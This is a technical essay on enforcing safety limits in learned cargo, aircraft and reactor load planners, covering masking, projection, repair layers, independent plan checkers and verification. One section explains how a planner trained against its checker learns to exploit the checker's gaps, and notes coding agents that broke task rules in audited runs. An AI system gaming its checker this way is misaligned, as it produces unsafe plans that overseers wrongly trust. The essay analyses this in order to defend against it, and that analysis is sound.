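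The guarantee also covers only what the test checks. Wilk (2026), in *Attention-based Reinforcement Learning for the Container Stowage Planning Problem*, trains a network to choose which container a crane should fetch from the yard next. The mask allows any container whose group matches the one required by the ship's plan, while an earlier stage settles stability and weight. Every choice is therefore valid under the mask, but this is not evidence about the ship's GM. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) makes the division explicit. Its output layer gives zero probability to any of 8,640 courses of action outside a certified set, and a separate method decides which ones belong in that set. An assessor should spend most of their effort on that method.

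In robotic packing, the test itself may be a trained network. Older masks use geometric rules, and one common rule accepts a box if more than half its base is supported or if the centre of its base lies within the area spanned by its supports. That rule ignores weight and softness, so it accepts a heavy box on top of a light, soft one. *Physics-Aware Robotic Palletization with Online Masking Inference* (2025) instead trains a network to predict from the box and the current stack which placements will be stable, and forbids the rest.

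*SHORE* (Shi and Fey, 2026) retrained that method and three others on sequences of 60 boxes in 12 shapes, half of them heavy. After each placement, a physics simulation ran for 80 milliseconds, and the attempt ended if any box had moved too far.

| Method | Use of stability | Volume filled | Collapses per 100 placements | Attempts ending in collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | Forbids placements the network rates unstable | 24% | 5.7 | 99% |
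| GOPT | Geometric mask; next box only, fixed orientation | 59% | 0.6 | 26% |
| GOPT+ | Geometric mask; any of five boxes, any orientation | 72% | 1.2 | 61% |
| SHORE | Geometric mask, plus a learned probability that weights each choice | 73% | 1.0 | 53% |

The learned mask let through placements that did not hold, and nearly every stack collapsed after about 16 boxes. On an easier set with four kinds of box, its figure was 14%. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison cannot establish that hard masking caused the failures. But a placement that passes a learned filter is only predicted to hold. Small risks also add up, since about one failure per hundred placements was enough to end half of SHORE's attempts.

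SHORE accepts some risk in exchange for more volume. That may suit a warehouse robot that can restack a fallen pile, but a planner for safety-critical loads should not trade away a safety limit. Also, 80 milliseconds of settling does not cover the accelerations of a flight.

### Projection

Projection suits a planner that outputs amounts. At each step, the ship planner of van Twiller and colleagues decides how many containers of one class to put in each location. A layer after the network then repeats the update

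$$x \leftarrow x - \eta A^\top (Ax-b)_+$$

and sets any negative amount to zero. The bracket measures the excess over each limit. Multiplying by Aᵀ passes that excess back to the locations that contributed to it, in proportion to their coefficients, and η sets the size of the step.

Suppose the network proposes 6 containers for one location and 3 for another, but the two together may hold at most 8, so the excess is 1. With η = ½, the layer takes half a container from each location, giving 5.5 and 2.5, which meets the limit exactly. But containers must be loaded whole, and rounding both numbers up gives 6 and 3 again, which exceeds the limit.

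With one limit and the right step size, a single step was enough. We now add a second limit for balance, which requires location 2 to hold at least 3.

| After step | Location 1 | Location 2 (at least 3) | Total (at most 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 2.75 | 8.25 |
| 3 | 5.375 | 2.75 | 8.125 |
| 10 | 5.087 | 2.946 | 8.033 |

Step 1 corrects the total by taking half a container from location 2, which leaves that location short. Step 2 puts some back, which makes the total wrong again. The amounts approach 5 and 3, a plan that meets both limits, but each later step removes only about a fifth of the remaining error, so no finite number of steps reaches them exactly.

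Van Twiller and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the sum of the squared excesses never rises and eventually settles. For linear limits, this sum has no false minimum, so if a feasible plan exists, the excess tends to zero. But a real planner must stop after a finite number of steps, and theirs stops when a step barely changes the total excess. In the example, the excesses add up to 0.5 after both step 1 and step 2, so this rule would stop at step 2, with each limit missed by a quarter of a container. Their steps are smaller than the one used here, so such an exact stall is unlikely, but a plan may still be infeasible when the total stops changing.

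The small steps are meant to help training. Some reinforcement learning algorithms need the probability of the plan that the simulator carried out, and projection changes that probability by squeezing many proposals together. A correction factor can account for the squeezing, but not if a whole range of proposals lands on one point. In the example with one limit, projection moves both (6, 3) and (7, 4) to (5.5, 2.5). Smaller steps keep such proposals slightly apart, so the correction works, but they also leave a residue. Without the correction, training with one of the two algorithms in the study often collapsed.

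### Repair

A repair step takes a proposed plan and edits it until it meets the limits. In the aft plan for the five-pallet aircraft, fuel burn moves the centre of gravity to 20.6 m in flight, past the limit of 20.4 m. A repair program could try swapping pairs of pallets. Swapping those at 12 m and 20 m gives 20.43 m, which is still over the limit, but swapping those at 16 m and 24 m gives 20.37 m, which passes.

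The repaired plan is only 3 cm inside the limit. Projection also tends to leave plans close to the limit, because the feasible plan nearest to an infeasible one lies on the edge of the feasible set. A designer who wants a margin must therefore give the repair or projection step a tighter limit than the real one.

Repair methods differ in what they guarantee. The simplest, clipping, reduces any amount above its maximum to that maximum. This enforces the maximum but may violate another limit. For example, removing containers from the bow moves the centre of gravity aft. A swap search has to test every limit after each swap and may run out of time. An exact solver can find the nearest feasible plan, or show that none exists, if its limits match the real ones.

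### Results for the ship planner

Van Twiller and colleagues tested their planner on four-port voyages of a simulated ship with a capacity of 1,000 twenty-foot units (TEU). The ship has ten bays, each split into deck and hold, which gives 20 locations. Cargo is divided into 12 classes by size, weight and type of contract. At each step, the planner distributes the cargo of one class travelling between one pair of ports over the 20 locations, subject to linear limits on demand, capacity and centre of gravity.

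All the cargo is synthetic. In 30 test voyages, demand follows the same bell-shaped distribution as in training. In 30 "generalisation" voyages, it follows a uniform distribution with the same mean and spread. These sets are large enough to compare average profits but far too small to rule out rare failures.

The main comparison is with a stochastic program, a conventional optimiser that plans over a tree of possible future demands. The other learned planners differ in how they enforce the limits. One solves a small convex optimisation problem exactly at every step. Another, based on the Frank–Wolfe method, blends a feasible plan with one expected to earn more profit. The "α-map" starts from a point well inside the limits and moves towards the raw proposal until it meets a boundary. "Recovery" in the table is a final repair by an exact solver. The figures are for soft actor-critic (SAC),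 one of the two training algorithms.

| Method | Training time | Profit, test | Profit, generalisation | Time per voyage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual projection + recovery | 31 min | 1,494 | 1,510 | 5 s |
| Exact convex layer | 19.5 h | 1,494 | 1,509 | 3 s |
| Frank–Wolfe | 23.3 h | 1,489 | 1,510 | 12 s |
| α-map | 11.4 h | 1,477 | 1,494 | 1 s |
| Penalty + recovery | 25 min | 1,307 | 1,324 | 2 s |
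| Primal–dual + recovery | 14 min | 1,000 | 996 | 1 s |
| Stochastic program | none | 1,659 | 1,672 | 52 to 57 min |

Gradual projection earned about 10% less than the stochastic program but ran in seconds, while the program took nearly an hour on a tree with 32 scenarios. Planners can usually wait no more than ten minutes. The program stayed within that limit with up to 16 scenarios, and with four it needed only four seconds. A smaller tree represents future demand more coarsely, so on a ship of this size the advantage of learning depends on how detailed a tree the shipping line needs.

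Gradual projection's advantage over the other projections is faster training. With the second algorithm, PPO, it trained in 22 minutes, while the others took 21 to 27 hours, again for similar profits. The penalty rows show that an exact repair can make a poorly trained planner's output feasible but not good. Penalty training earned 13% less than gradual projection with SAC and 28% less with PPO.

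The paper also gives violation norms of about 0.07 for gradual projection alone, 0.004 with recovery added, and 0.003 with a larger budget of 150 steps. A violation norm is the length of the vector of excesses, (Ax − b)₊, not the percentage of plans that are infeasible. The paper describes these norms as residual violations in training, so they do not measure how far the test plans were from the limits. Each norm combines excesses in containers, capacity and weight moments, so 0.07 could be a small fraction of a container or a slight imbalance. An assessor would need the largest excess for each limit, in its own unit, on finished plans.

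The planner's plans stayed feasible on voyages of six, eight and ten ports without retraining, though its share of the maximum revenue fell as the ship got fuller. A larger ship does require retraining.

### Masks and projection together

*AI2STOW*, by van Twiller and colleagues, scaled the method up to a ship of 20,000 TEU and added a rule, which planners use in practice, that all containers in a block must have the same destination. The rule makes later port calls quicker and is not a safety limit, but as with some safety limits, a mix of two allowed plans can break it. A block can be filled with containers for Rotterdam or with containers for Hamburg, but not with half of each, and projection tends to produce such mixes.

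A mask therefore handles this rule. For each destination, it keeps open the blocks that already hold cargo for that port. If they lack space, it opens just enough empty blocks, chosen at random but symmetrically fore and aft to help the balance. Projection then handles the remaining limits. It can put cargo back into a masked block, for instance by adding cargo forward when the ship is too heavy aft. The projection must therefore hold masked amounts at zero, or the mask must run again afterwards.

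| Final enforcement step | Feasible, 4 ports | Feasible, 5 ports | Feasible, 6 ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask + exact convex layer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mask + gradual projection | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, retuned | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mask + gradual projection + clipping | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None (penalty training only) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The network trained on four-port voyages. On longer voyages, it produces different amounts, and the same projection settings no longer bring them within the limits. Retuning the projection to allow slightly more steps and use a stricter stopping threshold eliminated the violations only on four-port voyages. Clipping the amounts to each location's capacity eliminated them on all three voyage lengths and reduced profit only a little, which suggests that the remaining violations were mostly of capacity.

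A version that trained and ran without the mask earned 18% more than the retuned masked planner, but none of its plans were feasible. Profit figures should therefore always come with feasibility figures for the same plans.

Even the exact convex layer allows slack in the stability limits, with a large penalty for using it. The planner loads one class of cargo at a time, so the ship may be out of balance partway through a port call even if the finished load would be balanced. Without the slack, the solver might then find no feasible step. But a penalty does not guarantee that the limits hold, so someone has to test the load at departure against the stability limits with the slack removed, and test the intermediate states against the limits that apply in port.

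### Exact methods for hard limits

Other researchers have worked on output layers that keep any network within its limits. DC3, published in 2021, is an influential early example. Its network outputs some of the variables, and the program computes the rest by solving the equations among the limits. The program then takes small corrective steps to reduce violations of the inequalities while keeping the equations satisfied. DC3 is guaranteed to converge only when the limits are linear, and like gradual projection, it stops after a finite number of steps.

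HardNet, a later layer, needs only one step for linear limits. In its simplest form, it replaces ηAᵀ in the projection update with the pseudoinverse A⁺, a matrix that takes account of how the limits overlap:

$$x \leftarrow x - A^{+}(Ax-b)_+$$

The proposal puts 6 in location 1 and 3 in location 2, while the limits allow a total of at most 8 and require at least 3 in location 2. The layer changes the proposal to exactly 5 and 3. It reduces the total by moving along the boundary of the location 2 limit, which the proposal already satisfies, so the load there stays at 3.

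*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) states that HardNet's one-step guarantee requires a feasible output for every input and limits that are independent of one another, so there can be no more limits than outputs. If the example had a third limit, at most 5.5 in location 1, the formula would return 5.33 and 2.83, which breaks both original limits, although 5 and 3 would satisfy all three. The 1,000-TEU ship has 25 limits on 20 amounts at every step (one on demand, 20 on capacity and four on the centre of gravity), so the guarantee would not cover it.

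The Πnet layer of Grontas and colleagues has no such restriction on the number of limits. It finds the nearest feasible point by alternating between two simpler sets whose overlap is the feasible set, which must be convex and non-empty. After a finite number of rounds, the output satisfies the equations and comes close to satisfying the inequalities. In tests with up to 1,000 variables, Πnet solved the vast majority of cases, while DC3's violations on the largest problems were too big for practical use. A case counted as solved if no limit was exceeded by more than 0.001 and the cost was within 5% of the best. The "non-convex" problems in these tests have a non-convex cost but linear limits, and the researchers generated every case to have a feasible answer.

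A load planner also needs a layer whose limits can change from case to case. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) distinguishes fixed feasible sets from those that depend on the input. Some fast layers need a lot of computation in advance for one fixed set, which rules them out for a ship whose cargo, fuel and ballast differ at every port.

*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles non-linear limits by approximating each one with a straight line at the current point, taking a HardNet step, and repeating. The plain step can stall because it does not move towards the boundary of a satisfied limit, even when that is the way to the feasible set. HardNet++ adds a damping term that allows some movement in that direction. Under certain conditions, the violation then shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step, so the layer can bring it within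 any tolerance above zero.

### Testing the claim "feasible by construction"

Suppliers and researchers may describe a planner with one of these layers as "feasible by construction" or "feasible by design". The cargo on the ship can still violate the limits even when the layer's output satisfies them.

Non-convex limits are the hardest case. Suppose a container of dangerous goods stands in bay 4, and another must be at least two bays away. The second can go in bay 2 or lower, or in bay 6 or higher, so its bay number x must satisfy (x − 2)(x − 6) ≥ 0. If the network proposes bay 4, the left-hand side has zero slope there, so HardNet++ has no direction in which to correct the proposal and leaves the container in the forbidden bay. The theorem still holds because its conditions exclude this case, but a planner that handles dangerous goods cannot rely on it. A mask that rules out the forbidden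 bays enforces this limit easily. Lashing forces are harder to handle because HardNet++'s guarantee requires smooth limits, and the force in a lashing rod has a kink where the rod goes slack.

Rounding affects any planner that works in fractions. *AI2STOW* leaves rounding to the later stage that assigns each container a slot, because earlier work found that fractional master plans gave better results. But with 12 classes of cargo, rounding to the nearest container could add up to six containers to one location for a single destination. Rounding everything down keeps the plan within capacity but can still upset the balance. The feasibility figures for the master plan therefore do not apply to the plan that the cranes carry out. The problem is worse on an aircraft, where a pallet cannot be split between two positions, so a mask over positions is the more natural tool.

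Solver tolerance is easy to overlook because it looks tiny. *AI2STOW* measures position along the ship on a scale from 0 to 2. If the bays span 300 m, an error of 0.001 on that scale is 15 cm. Designers should convert the tolerance for each limit into its physical unit and tighten the limit by at least that much before the layer runs.

The feasible set may also be empty, for example when a late booking has to go on board or when unloading leaves the remaining cargo out of balance. A mask then leaves no options, which the program must detect. Projection gives no such signal. Suppose one limit requires a total of at most 8 and another, entered by mistake, requires at least 10. The two corrections to a proposal of 6 and 3 cancel out, so the layer stops at once and returns 6 and 3 as its plan, although the total of 9 breaks both limits. An exact solver would report that no plan exists, unless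 its limits have slack, in which case it too returns a plan. The program around the layer therefore has to test the rounded plan against every original limit, without slack, and withhold any plan that fails.

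## Checking every plan independently

Even when finding a good load plan takes a vast search, checking it takes little more than arithmetic. An operator can therefore treat the planner as untrusted and rely on a plan checker, a small separate program that redoes the calculations for each finished plan and rejects any that breaks one of the original limits. The checker doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it works equally well on plans from a neural network, a solver or code written by a language model.

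### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives a theory of this division of labour. With every answer, a certifying algorithm returns a witness, an easily checked proof that the answer is correct. The paper's first example translates directly to cargo. Suppose a ship has two holds, and certain pairs of containers may not share one. If a valid split exists, the split is the witness, because anyone can check that each forbidden pair is separated. If none exists, the witness is a ring of an odd number of containers in which no container may share a hold with the next. The holds would have to alternate around the ring, but an odd number would put the last container in the same hold as the first, which is forbidden. The user can follow this proof without knowing why such a ring always exists when no split does.

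The feasibility of a load plan can likewise be checked from the plan itself, without a separate witness. Ordinary testing compares a program's output with known correct answers, which exist for only a few inputs, whereas a checker tests the output for every input the program receives. It catches errors in the method as well as in the code.

Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted the approach for LEDA, a library of algorithms, after one of its early programs wrongly reported that some networks could not be drawn without crossing lines. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports that by 2010 several years of intensive use had revealed no error in any of the library's graph algorithms.

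Small checkers can still be wrong. One LEDA checker handled matchings, which in loading terms pair pallets with positions without using any pallet or position twice. It confirmed that a matching was as large as possible but never tested whether each pair was permitted, so it could have accepted a pallet in a position where the pallet does not fit. Its programmers had taken that test for granted and noticed it was missing only when researchers tried to verify the checker formally.

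Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a program meets its specification on every input. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) sets out a method for verifying checkers. Verifying a checker is far easier than verifying the program that finds the answer. Abdulaziz and colleagues estimate the effort of verifying LEDA's 330-line matching program at several person-years. They also note that the checker's proof covered a hand translation, not the library's C++ code, so an assessor should ask whether the verified program is the one that runs. For load plans, formal verification is realistic for the bookkeeping and the linear limits. Lashing forces and damage stability need much larger calculations, for which comparison with a second program is more practical evidence.

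### When a solver reports that no plan exists

A plan can be checked directly for feasibility, but a solver's claim that no feasible plan exists doesn't come with comparable evidence. Operators respond to that claim by leaving cargo behind or delaying departure, and they also come under pressure to relax a limit. The solver can support the claim with a proof log, which records every reasoning step it used to rule out plans. A separate program, the proof verifier, then repeats the steps to check them.

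In the five-pallet aircraft, let a weakened floor restrict three of the positions to 3,000 kg. The three heaviest pallets then have only two positions between them. Write $x_{ij} = 1$ if heavy pallet $i$ goes in strong position $j$, and 0 otherwise. Each heavy pallet needs a strong position, and each strong position takes at most one pallet:

$$x_{i1} + x_{i2} \ge 1 \;\; (i = 1,2,3), \qquad -x_{1j} - x_{2j} - x_{3j} \ge -1 \;\; (j = 1,2)$$

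Adding the five inequalities cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≥ 1, so no plan exists. VeriPB checks proofs made of steps like this one, using linear inequalities whose variables are 0 or 1. Integer programs for aircraft loading also use 0-1 variables. Other problems mix whole numbers with fractions, such as containers and tonnes of ballast. For these, *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) presents a format called VIPR, whose statements a verifier can check one by one. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) uses proof logs to show that no cheaper plan exists, which matters more for cost than for safety.

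A verified log shows that one answer is correct, but not that the solver is free of bugs, as *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) points out. The answer also applies only to the problem in the file. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns that a programming error can make that problem differ from the intended one, and adds a second checker for the input. If someone has typed a floor limit as 300 kg instead of 3,000, a valid proof that nothing fits does not show that nothing fits under the real limit.

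Verification time matters when a flight leaves in half an hour. *PBLean* (2026) compares two formally verified tools on a mathematical problem. The stand-alone checker CakePB took under a second, while PBLean, which turns proofs into theorems that mathematicians can reuse, took about 200 seconds.

The largest trial of the whole arrangement comes from outside load planning. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent write solvers for 189 families of logic problem and accepted an answer only after a verifier passed it. On a score that combines speed with problems solved, the new solvers were on average 12 times better than the best of four competition-winning solvers for each family, or 5 times better with verification time included. In one family, including verification time turned a 917-fold advantage into a 3.6-fold disadvantage,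 because the solver wrote proofs quickly but they were slow to check.

When Green and colleagues ran the solvers on families they were not written for, the verifiers rejected the output of seven combinations of solver and family. One rejection exposed a real error in a solver, which read its input in 64 KiB blocks and dropped any minus sign at the edge of a block. The other six were false alarms caused by a bug in an unverified program that prepared proofs for the verified checker. A bug is safer there than in the checker because it can block a correct answer but cannot get a wrong one accepted. False alarms still waste time, and a crew that has seen several may be slow to believe a real one.

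### The checker's procedure

A plan checker for cargo has six steps.

1. Read the plan, and refuse any file that departs from the agreed format or units. Work in whole kilograms and millimetres where possible, because rounding can tip a comparison at the limit. Most of LEDA's first geometric programs were wrong because they relied on rounded decimals.
2. Confirm that every item on the cargo list appears exactly once, that nothing else appears, and that no two items occupy the same space.
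3. Recalculate all weights and moments from the source records, ignoring any totals in the planner's file. This cannot catch a weight that is wrong in the records themselves.
4. Test every limit at every stage: after each item goes on, at departure, during the journey and at arrival.
5. Report the margin for each limit at its worst stage.
6. Accept the plan only if every test has run and passed. A missing value means rejection.

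The table shows the result for the two plans for the small aircraft, loaded from the front. A negative margin is a breach.

| Test | Aft plan | Margin | Central plan | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallets placed exactly once | 5 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 | – |
| Heaviest position, at most 6,000 kg | 5,500 kg | 500 kg | 5,500 kg | 500 kg |
| Total mass, at most 82,000 kg | 80,000 kg | 2,000 kg | 80,000 kg | 2,000 kg |
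| Rearmost centre of gravity during loading, at most 20.8 m | 20.4 m | 0.4 m | 20.0 m | 0.8 m |
| Centre of gravity at take-off, 19.6 to 20.4 m | 20.4 m | 0 | 19.875 m | 0.275 m |
| Centre of gravity after burning 10,000 kg of fuel, same range | 20.6 m | −0.2 m | 20.0 m | 0.4 m |
| Result | Reject | | Accept | |

Only the last test detects the problem in the aft plan. As long as fuel comes from a single tank location, the centre of gravity moves in one direction, so if its allowed range is fixed, tests at the start and end of the flight are enough. An aircraft that draws on several tanks in turn also needs a test at each changeover.

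Without steps 2 and 6, the checker can wrongly pass the aft plan. If the weight of the rear pallet is blank and the checker reads the blank as zero, the centre of gravity comes out at 19.84 m at take-off and 19.97 m after the fuel burn, and the plan passes. It also passes if the file lists the 2,500 kg pallet twice and leaves out the 5,500 kg one. The loaders would then find a heavy pallet on the ramp with no position in the plan.

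The wording of the test also affects whether it catches an undefined result. Many programming languages represent such a result as a special value, "not a number", and treat any comparison with it as false. A checker that rejects a plan if the centre of gravity is greater than 20.4 m will therefore pass a plan whose centre of gravity is undefined, while one that accepts a plan only if the centre of gravity is at most 20.4 m will reject it.

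The loaders must receive exactly the file that the checker accepted. Any later change, even a swap of two pallets, needs a new check.

### Approved checkers on ships

Many ships already carry plan checkers, usually called loading computers, that classification societies have approved. The societies' international association, IACS, writes common requirements, including UR L5 for stability software. The third revision of UR L5, IACS's *Computer Software for Onboard Stability Calculations* (2017), sets out the approval procedure. Lloyd's Register's *Design Appraisal Document* (2022) applies the fourth revision, which IACS issued in June 2020, to a program called K-Load.

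The society takes at least four loading conditions from the ship's approved stability information and compares the program's results with that information, or with the results of an independent program given identical input. The conditions normally range from the deepest draught to light ballast, with every compartment loaded at least once, and include a departure and an arrival. When the program is installed, the ship's master has a stored test case recalculated in front of a surveyor. One procedure is to change the weights enough to alter the draught or displacement by at least 10%, confirm that the results change logically, and then restore the original case. The master repeats a test at each annual survey.

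IACS's *Recommendations on Loading Instruments* (2020) also call for at least four test conditions for hull strength. An approval lapses if the manufacturer changes the algorithms without the society's agreement. The newest of these documents, IACS's *Requirements for Lashing Software* (UR C6, 2024), covers securing forces. It requires the master to check the software every year against stored test cases, and the software must reject impossible input such as a negative draught. The societies apply UR C6 uniformly only to container ships contracted for construction from 1 July 2025, so most of today's fleet falls outside it.

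| Quantity | Accepted difference from the reference | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 2% | UR L5 |
| GM | 1% or 5 cm, whichever is greater | UR L5 |
| Righting lever GZ | 5% or 5 cm, whichever is greater | UR L5 |
| Area under the GZ curve | 5% or 0.0012 m·rad, whichever is greater | UR L5 |
| Shear force, bending and torsion moments | 5% | Loading instruments |
| Forces on containers and lashings | Below 1% of the allowable value | UR C6 |

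The UR L5 figures apply to programs that calculate from a model of the hull. Programs that only look up approved tables must reproduce the tables exactly and the results almost exactly.

Approval of a loading computer may not cover every limit on the list. Lloyd's Register's approval of K-Load excludes bridge visibility and applies only when a user defines the load, not when sensors supply tank levels or draughts. It also leaves the master responsible for the cargo data. Requirements also differ. Polish Register of Shipping's *Computer Software for Onboard Stability Calculations* (2021) explicitly requires software that works through damage cases to include them for both sides of the ship, while the 2017 IACS text leaves this to the applicable rules. A ship with an uneven load might survive flooding on one side but not on the other. An assessor should therefore match each limit on the list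 to a test that someone has approved.

Four test conditions are also a small sample, and they resemble conventional loads because they come from the ship's own approved information. A learned planner may propose loads unlike any of them. A sensible extra test is to run several hundred of the planner's own plans through both the loading computer and a second program, concentrating on plans close to a limit.

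### Why a tolerance calls for a margin

The tolerance on GM is 1% or 5 cm, whichever is greater. One per cent exceeds 5 cm only when GM is above 5 m, so at the values that matter for safety the tolerance is 5 cm, a third of the 15 cm minimum under the general criteria. An approved program may therefore show a GM of 15 cm when the reference value is 10 cm, and a checker that compares this result with the bare minimum will accept the plan.

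To allow for the accepted error, the checker must require a calculated GM of at least 0.20 m. For the same reason, the calculated bending moment should stay below 95% of the permitted value, the force in a lashing rod should stay below 99% of its rating, and the area under the GZ curve up to 30° should be at least 0.0578 m·rad instead of 0.055.

These margins cover only calculation errors, so wrong weights and cargo movement need separate margins. The societies also establish the tolerances only for the conditions they test. The error could be larger under other conditions, which is another reason to compare two programs on the planner's own output.

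### The value of a second program

Suppose a planner produces one bad plan in 1,000, and the checker misses one bad plan in 10,000. Multiplying these rates gives one accepted bad plan in 10 million. That figure is valid only if the checker is no more likely to miss this planner's bad plans than other bad plans.

Software engineers have tested a similar assumption. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides the output, in the hope that the teams make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on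 a million more and compared its outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

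About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle can be 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. They made the same mistake because this part of the problem was difficult, not because the specification was wrong.

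The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and several former students objected that the programmers had followed no disciplined method and that testing had been inadequate. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the programs in their experiment failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available. None of the critics' experiments had tested independence. A NASA-led study tested it in 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and also found that failures were not independent.

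The reply also reports that a single program failed on average in 0.0007 of tests, while a group of three different programs voting by majority failed in 0.00004, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been about 0.000001. A second program is therefore well worth having, but multiplying failure rates greatly overstates its value. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

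Language models have made extra versions easier to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes renewed experiments with them. Two checkers written by the same model are products of the same training and may contain the same misreadings of a manual, so they may be less independent than checkers written by two human teams.

To see what a shared fault does to the first calculation, let $p$ be the planner's rate of bad plans, $q$ the share of ordinary bad plans that the checker misses, and $\beta$ the share of bad plans that come from a fault in both programs. The checker misses all of the latter, so

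$$P(\text{bad plan accepted}) = p\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,q]$$

With $p$ = 1/1,000, $q$ = 1/10,000 and $\beta$ = 1%, about 1 plan in 100,000 is bad but accepted, a hundred times as many as before. An operator that makes 100,000 plans a year would accept about one bad plan a year instead of one a century. Improving the checker hardly helps, because the rate is still 1 in 100,000 even with $q$ = 0. The 1% is invented. The 1986 experiment cannot supply the true share for a planner and its checker, but it gives no reason to assume that the share is zero.

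The planner and the checker may share the list of limits, the hull data, the weight records, a software library or an author, and anything they share needs to be identified. Yang Ming uses the same approved software ashore and on board some ships, which lets the crew catch late changes to the cargo, but any error in that software will pass both checks. The person who writes the checker should therefore work from the manuals and certificates without seeing the planner's code. A final test inside the planner is useful, but it is not an independent check if it calls the same functions as the planner's mask or repair step.

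### Planners trained against their checker

Even a checker with separate code and data loses some of its independence if the planner is trained against it. If the reward depends on the checker's verdict, and the checker accepts some plans it should reject, those plans can carry more cargo or burn less fuel than sound ones. Training then makes the planner more likely to produce plans that the checker wrongly accepts, although nobody intended this.

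A checker for the small aircraft that omits the in-flight stage would miss the 20 of 120 possible plans that break the limit in flight. A planner that chose at random among accepted plans would be wrong one time in six. A planner rewarded for low fuel burn settles on the aft plan, which is one of the 20, so it is wrong every time. A miss rate measured on randomly chosen plans is therefore a poor estimate of how often such a planner is wrong.

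Repeated attempts have a similar effect without any training. Suppose a ship's true GM is 0.11 m, which is 4 cm below the required 0.15 m, and the checker's error is equally likely to fall anywhere within 5 cm either way. The plan then has a 10% chance of passing. If the planner may submit 20 slight variants, and the errors vary independently between them, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. If the checker instead requires 0.20 m, none can pass, because the added margin is as large as the greatest possible error. Such a margin does not protect against a missing test.

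The other main defence is to keep the final checker out of training. Designers can train against a different implementation with tighter limits. Green and colleagues did something comparable with coding agents, showing them results only for a training set and holding back other problems for the final evaluation. They also audited all the agents' runs, found seven in which an agent broke the rules of the task, and repeated those runs.

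Engineers can easily lose this separation by retraining the planner on plans that the final checker rejected, or by picking the version with the highest pass rate, because the checker then becomes part of the training. If they do either, they should measure the checker's miss rate again on plans from the new version. It also helps to audit a random sample of accepted plans with a slower, more complete calculation, especially if the sample favours plans with small margins.

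### When the check is a costly simulation

Nuclear engineers face the same problem, but their plans are much harder to check. The core of a large pressurised water reactor holds roughly 200 fuel assemblies, each a bundle of fuel rods. At each refuelling, the operator replaces some assemblies and rearranges others. The pattern determines how power spreads through the core until the next refuelling, and it must keep the hottest rods within their limits. Paul Seurin and Koroush Shirvan of MIT have used reinforcement learning to train planners to find such patterns. A reactor simulator scores each proposed pattern on its cost and on how well it meets the limits. Their later method, PEARL, searches for patterns that make different trade-offs between several objectives.

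A short calculation cannot show that a loading pattern is safe. Moving one fuel assembly changes the neutron flow in its neighbours, and the fuel changes as it burns, so the simulator has to solve equations for the whole core at many points in time. The simulator is far too large for the kind of formal verification that suits a small checker, so confidence in it comes mainly from comparing its results with measurements from real reactors.

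Because the full simulator is slow to run, it is reasonable to screen candidate plans with a fast trained approximation, but the final decision has to be based on the full calculation. If the planner was trained against the full simulator, running that simulator again cannot reveal an error the planner has learned to exploit. A second code with different numerical methods and nuclear data is more likely to reveal it. Operators can also test the prediction physically by measuring the core at low power after refuelling, before they raise it to full power.

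Reactor engineers can plan a refuelling far enough in advance to run slow calculations, but ship and freighter planners have far less time. If lashing forces or damage stability take minutes to calculate, the full check has to start early enough to leave time to produce and check another plan if the first is rejected.

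## Proving properties of the network

A plan checker tests one finished plan at a time. Neural-network verification aims to prove, before a planner goes into service, that its network gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated region. With f for the network, X for the region and F for the set of acceptable outputs, the claim is

$$f(x) \in F \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

For the small aircraft, X might contain every set of five pallets weighing 2,000 to 6,000 kg each, and F might contain every output that keeps the heaviest pallet out of the tail position. Verification can end in a proof, a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside F), or a timeout.

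*Verification of the learned model*, University of York guidance on assuring autonomous systems, accepts evidence from testing or from analysis of the network itself. Load weights vary continuously, so tests can only sample the region of inputs being checked. A proof covers the whole region but nothing outside it, so the program around the network has to reject loads beyond the region, such as a 6,200 kg pallet.

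### Bounding the output

A trained network is a long, fixed formula that alternates weighted sums with a simple function, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A verifier works out how large or small the formula's output can get.

Take an invented network whose inputs are the fill levels of a ship's port and starboard ballast tanks, each between 0 (empty) and 1 (full). Its output measures the imbalance:

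$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

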